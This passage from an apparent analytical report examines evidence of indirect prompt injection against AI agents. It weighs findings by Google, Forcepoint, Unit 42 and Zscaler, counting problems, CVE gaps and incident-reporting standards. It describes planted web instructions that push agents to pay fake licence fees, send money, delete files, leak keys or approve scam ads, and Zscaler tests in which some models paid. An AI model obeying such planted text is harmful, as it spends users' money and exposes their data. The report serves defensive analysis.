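| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages | Types of planted text and a 32% rise in malicious ones, without a total | None shown | Gemini and other AI products |
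| Sewani, for Forcepoint | Public websites, using four phrases | 10 pages | None shown | Security software that blocks the listed pages |
| Zscaler | Not specified | Two campaigns | Only in its own test agent | A security service that detects such pages |

Google was the most cautious. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini sort the results, then had people check them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and sites trying to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google thought the file-deletion commands it showed were unlikely to work.

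The 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026 is hard to interpret without a total. It could be an increase from 25 pages to 33, which might easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's size and contents also change from month to month, and Google doesn't explain how it allowed for this.

AI News (2026) reported that, according to Google, public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google's post describes attempts but no hijacked agent.

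Sewani also goes beyond the evidence, writing that in every case "a real-world action executes", although the report identifies no agent that read any of the ten pages. A later Forcepoint page calls them "working attacks". Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* does describe a successful attack by the company, but this was a laboratory test on one unprotected email summariser.

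Some of Forcepoint's ten pages don't look much like attacks. One contains a request for the AI to write a poem about corn. Another, on an engineer's personal site, contains a request to credit the engineer and mention cows. A third is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani reads the label as cover in case somebody inspects the code, but it may just be a joke.

Sewani classifies another page as an attempt to steal API keys, which are passwords that programs use. But the page also contains an instruction for the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The page may be a puzzle whose maker wanted to stop people from solving it with AI.

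The request for $5,000 through PayPal on another page is more worrying, and Unit 42 had already listed it in March. Unit 42's most elaborate case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The advertiser clearly had criminal intentions, which makes this a much better example of an observed attack than a poem about corn. Unit 42 calls it the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but says in the text below that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in use.

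Unit 42 also found that "irrelevant output" was the most common aim, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. It gave no total, so 28.6% could be 6 cases out of 21 or 600 out of 2,100. These percentages describe what Palo Alto Networks' systems detected, which may be quite different from what is on the web. For example, Unit 42 reports that instructions were most often delivered in plainly visible text (37.8%), while Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of instructions were invisible to people.

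Zscaler did the most to test whether the attacks it found could work. In the first campaign, attackers used a fake documentation site to tell coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sealed environment. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

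In the second, a site impersonates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model mistook the fake site for the real one when given both. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when its other sources included no official page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was its only source.

Zscaler says these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they come from simulated tests of real attack pages. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the payment requested on the site, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the site also shows its payment options to human visitors. The headline of Paganini's (2026) report on the campaigns, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, could easily suggest that agents outside the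 tests had paid.

### Tools for criminals

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Such tools could matter a lot because, although anyone can write a planted instruction, hiding it in two dozen ways and putting it on hundreds of sites is tedious work that software could do well.

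Earlier reports contain signs of automation. One promotional text that Google found seemed to come from a program for improving search rankings. In the scam advertisement, the attacker numbered and labelled the hiding methods, which suggests a template. Zscaler traced the payment scam to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site.

These hints make Underhill's claim plausible, but a tool in development is not yet an attack. As recently as April, Google had seen no sign that attackers were using published data-theft techniques on a large scale. An observed attempt would require a page or email linked to the tool that made it, and confirmed harm would also require a victim. Sellers of criminal software have good reason to exaggerate what it can do, so an advertisement alone would be weak evidence.

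### What the searches miss and what they count twice

All these keyword searches would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was written as instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI. They would probably also have missed the false refund amounts and invented policies used for task tampering, which contain no order to disregard anything. Khodayari and colleagues add that their method may miss instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling or in images.

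Searches of the public web also can't find private attacks. Common Crawl doesn't contain anyone's mailbox, calendar or company files, and it leaves out most social media. An attacker who controls a website can also show planted text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The most dangerous attacks may therefore be the least likely to be counted, because someone who targets a single company has no reason to put the text where a crawler will find it.

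The rate of hidden injections also varies by source. Researchers found them in 2.6% of sampled posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, compared with about 0.0008% of pages in Common Crawl.

Other errors make the totals too high. In the larger collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. One of them, which asks the AI to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Nearly all of these hosts seem to carry it in the same unusual header. They could belong to a thousand people who copied the same idea, but it seems at least as likely that they belong to a single company. Another template, which asks for a story, appears 1,463 times on two hosts.

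The reports also use different units. One of Forcepoint's ten pages has hidden text that sends users to the site's own address and then tells the AI to stop. In the web study, a template with the same content appears 1,262 times on 359 pages of one host. If this is the same site, it counts as one incident in Forcepoint's report and 1,262 instructions in the web study.

The companies' lists also overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. The PayPal page is in both Unit 42's and Sewani's, and a site selling running shoes to AI agents is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

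Repeated wording can also make unconnected attacks look organised. Sewani takes shared wording as a sign of organised tools, but Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition and saw no evidence of coordination. People often copy jokes and tricks from each other, and anyone can remember the best-known prompt injection.

These errors don't cancel out, because the overcounting mostly involves harmless text on public pages, while the undercounting mostly involves carefully hidden attacks. The totals could therefore greatly overstate hostile activity on the public web and still miss most of the serious attacks.

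### Why so few flaws get a number

A CVE identifies a flaw in a particular piece of software so that its users can check whether they have the flaw and whether they have installed the fix. Attacks and victims don't get CVEs, and neither do many of the flaws behind prompt-injection attacks.

One reason incidents go uncounted is that companies run most AI products on their own servers. A company can repair a flaw for all its customers at once, and the customers have no version number to check and nothing to install. Defences may also change constantly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. If a company retrains its model and adjusts its filters every few weeks, even its own engineers may find it hard to say which change stopped which attack.

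But companies can still publish notices of flaws they have repaired. Microsoft assigned CVEs to both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, although customers didn't have to do anything to repair EchoLeak. Without such a notice, customers don't know to check their records for the period when the flaw was open.

Makers also dispute whether a model's behaviour is a vulnerability. ServiceNow told Aaron Costello that its agents were working as intended. OpenAI closed Johann Rehberger's first report about false memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue. Amazon issued a CVE for one way of making Kiro change its own settings. A researcher who found another way says Amazon did not issue one for hers, even though both had the same basic cause.

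The makers have a point, because any current model will follow some planted text. A catalogue with an entry for every wording that works would never end, and no repair would let anyone close an entry. But most of the attacks on real products also needed a specific software flaw, such as an approved address that could relay data or a settings file that the agent could rewrite. A company can describe, repair and test ordinary flaws like these. It would make sense to give each one a CVE and to treat the model's general tendency to follow planted text as a known limitation.

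### Scores made for other software

A severity score helps a company decide which flaw to repair first. Under the usual scoring system, the score depends partly on whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to take part, and how much data the attacker could read or change. These factors are fairly easy to determine for a database flaw, which usually behaves the same way every time.

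The same planted text may work against an AI product on one try in fifty. The scoring system rates difficulty as either low or high, and neither fits very well, because the attack may be easy for someone who can send a thousand emails but won't be for someone who gets a single chance.

The damage also depends on what each customer has connected. An assistant might be able to read only a shared calendar at one company and search every contract at another, but the score is the same for both. Scorers have to decide where the product ends, and they can disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak's score.

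Unit 42 avoids some of these problems by rating planted texts by what the attacker wanted, since defenders rarely know which techniques succeed. But it therefore rates a hidden comment that tells an AI to delete its database as "critical", even if no assistant that reads the page has a database to delete, and the $5,000 PayPal request as only "high".

### One CVE in eight incidents

OWASP, the organisation behind a widely used list of AI security risks, is reported to have reviewed eight incidents in early 2026 and found a CVE for only one. This fits the pattern of disputes and silent repairs, but it is weak evidence. The eight were incidents that had reached the news, not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 53% for the share of all incidents with a CVE.

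An incident without a CVE doesn't always mean that someone failed to report a flaw. A company that gives its own agent too much access has made a configuration mistake, and a stolen password may not involve a product flaw at all. Interpreting the figure would require checking whether each of the eight cases involved a specific flaw to catalogue.

A review of known incidents also misses the unknown ones, and other reporting rules fill only part of that gap. Breach notices to state attorneys general revealed details of the Instagram takeovers, but the laws that require these notices mainly cover personal information. An agent that deletes a company's backups or pays an inflated refund may cause serious losses without requiring a notice.

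### Damage that nobody traces to the text

Many victims have no reason to report anything. A successful attack can end with a normal-looking answer, and even a user who discovers the damage may blame something else. If an attack makes Maria's assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary, she'll probably assume the assistant made a mistake, as AI assistants often do.

Maria's employer may not learn much from its records. The mail server's log shows that the assistant opened a file with a valid token, which it does all day. If the data left from the AI company's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the employer's network records may show nothing. The AI company may have a record of the model's context and tool calls, but it doesn't know which transfers Maria would have approved. Neither company can identify the attack from its own records alone, and either may have deleted them by the time someone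 asks.

Investigators who find planted text still have to establish whether it caused the agent's action. Suppose a refund agent overpaid a buyer whose letter contained a false amount. The letter may have caused the overpayment, or the agent may have misread the order. Investigators can save the original context and rerun it, say 20 times with the false amount and 20 times without it. If the agent overpays eight times with the false amount and never without it, the letter almost certainly had an effect. If it overpays eight times with it and seven times without it, the agent is probably just unreliable.

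This works only if someone kept the full context and the same version of the model is still available. A single rerun that fails proves very little, since many successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition also failed when the organisers repeated them.

Investigators may never find the injected text, because an attacker can delete it or change the web page after the agent has read it. In the Cline case, Michael Bargury recovered a deleted GitHub issue only because a public archive had kept a copy, and corporate mailboxes have no public archive.

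As a result, the number of confirmed cases is a poor guide to the number of actual ones. The confirmed number could be small because attacks rarely succeed, or because successful attacks rarely leave enough evidence to confirm them. Researchers could learn which explanation is right from better incident reports, but not from better tests of models.

### What an incident report should contain

A company that reports an incident should include at least the following:

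- **The product and its settings.** This means the versions of the model and the harness, the connected tools, the safeguards that were on, and which actions needed approval.
- **The path of the text.** The report should say where the text was, who was able to write there, and when the product read it. Investigators should keep the exact wording, but the public version needs only a description.
- **The request and the permissions.** Readers need to know what the user had asked for, and whose access the agent used.
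- **The actions, in order.** These include the tool calls, any approvals, and what data left or changed. Without them, nobody can tell an attempt from a success.
- **The evidence for the cause.** The report should give the results of any reruns with and without the text, and any other explanation that still fits, such as a stolen password or a missing permission check.
- **The number of victims, and how the company counted them.** Downloads, machines, accounts and people are different things. A company that knows only an upper or lower limit should say which it is.
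- **The repair.** This means what changed, on what date, and whether anyone has since tried the old attack and some variations of it.

A company can't publish all of this, because the context may contain other people's private messages. It could publish a summary and share the planted text and detailed records in confidence with the product's maker and an outside investigator. It should also say which records it doesn't have, because "no evidence of misuse" means much more from a company that has kept a year of tool calls than from one that deletes them after a week.
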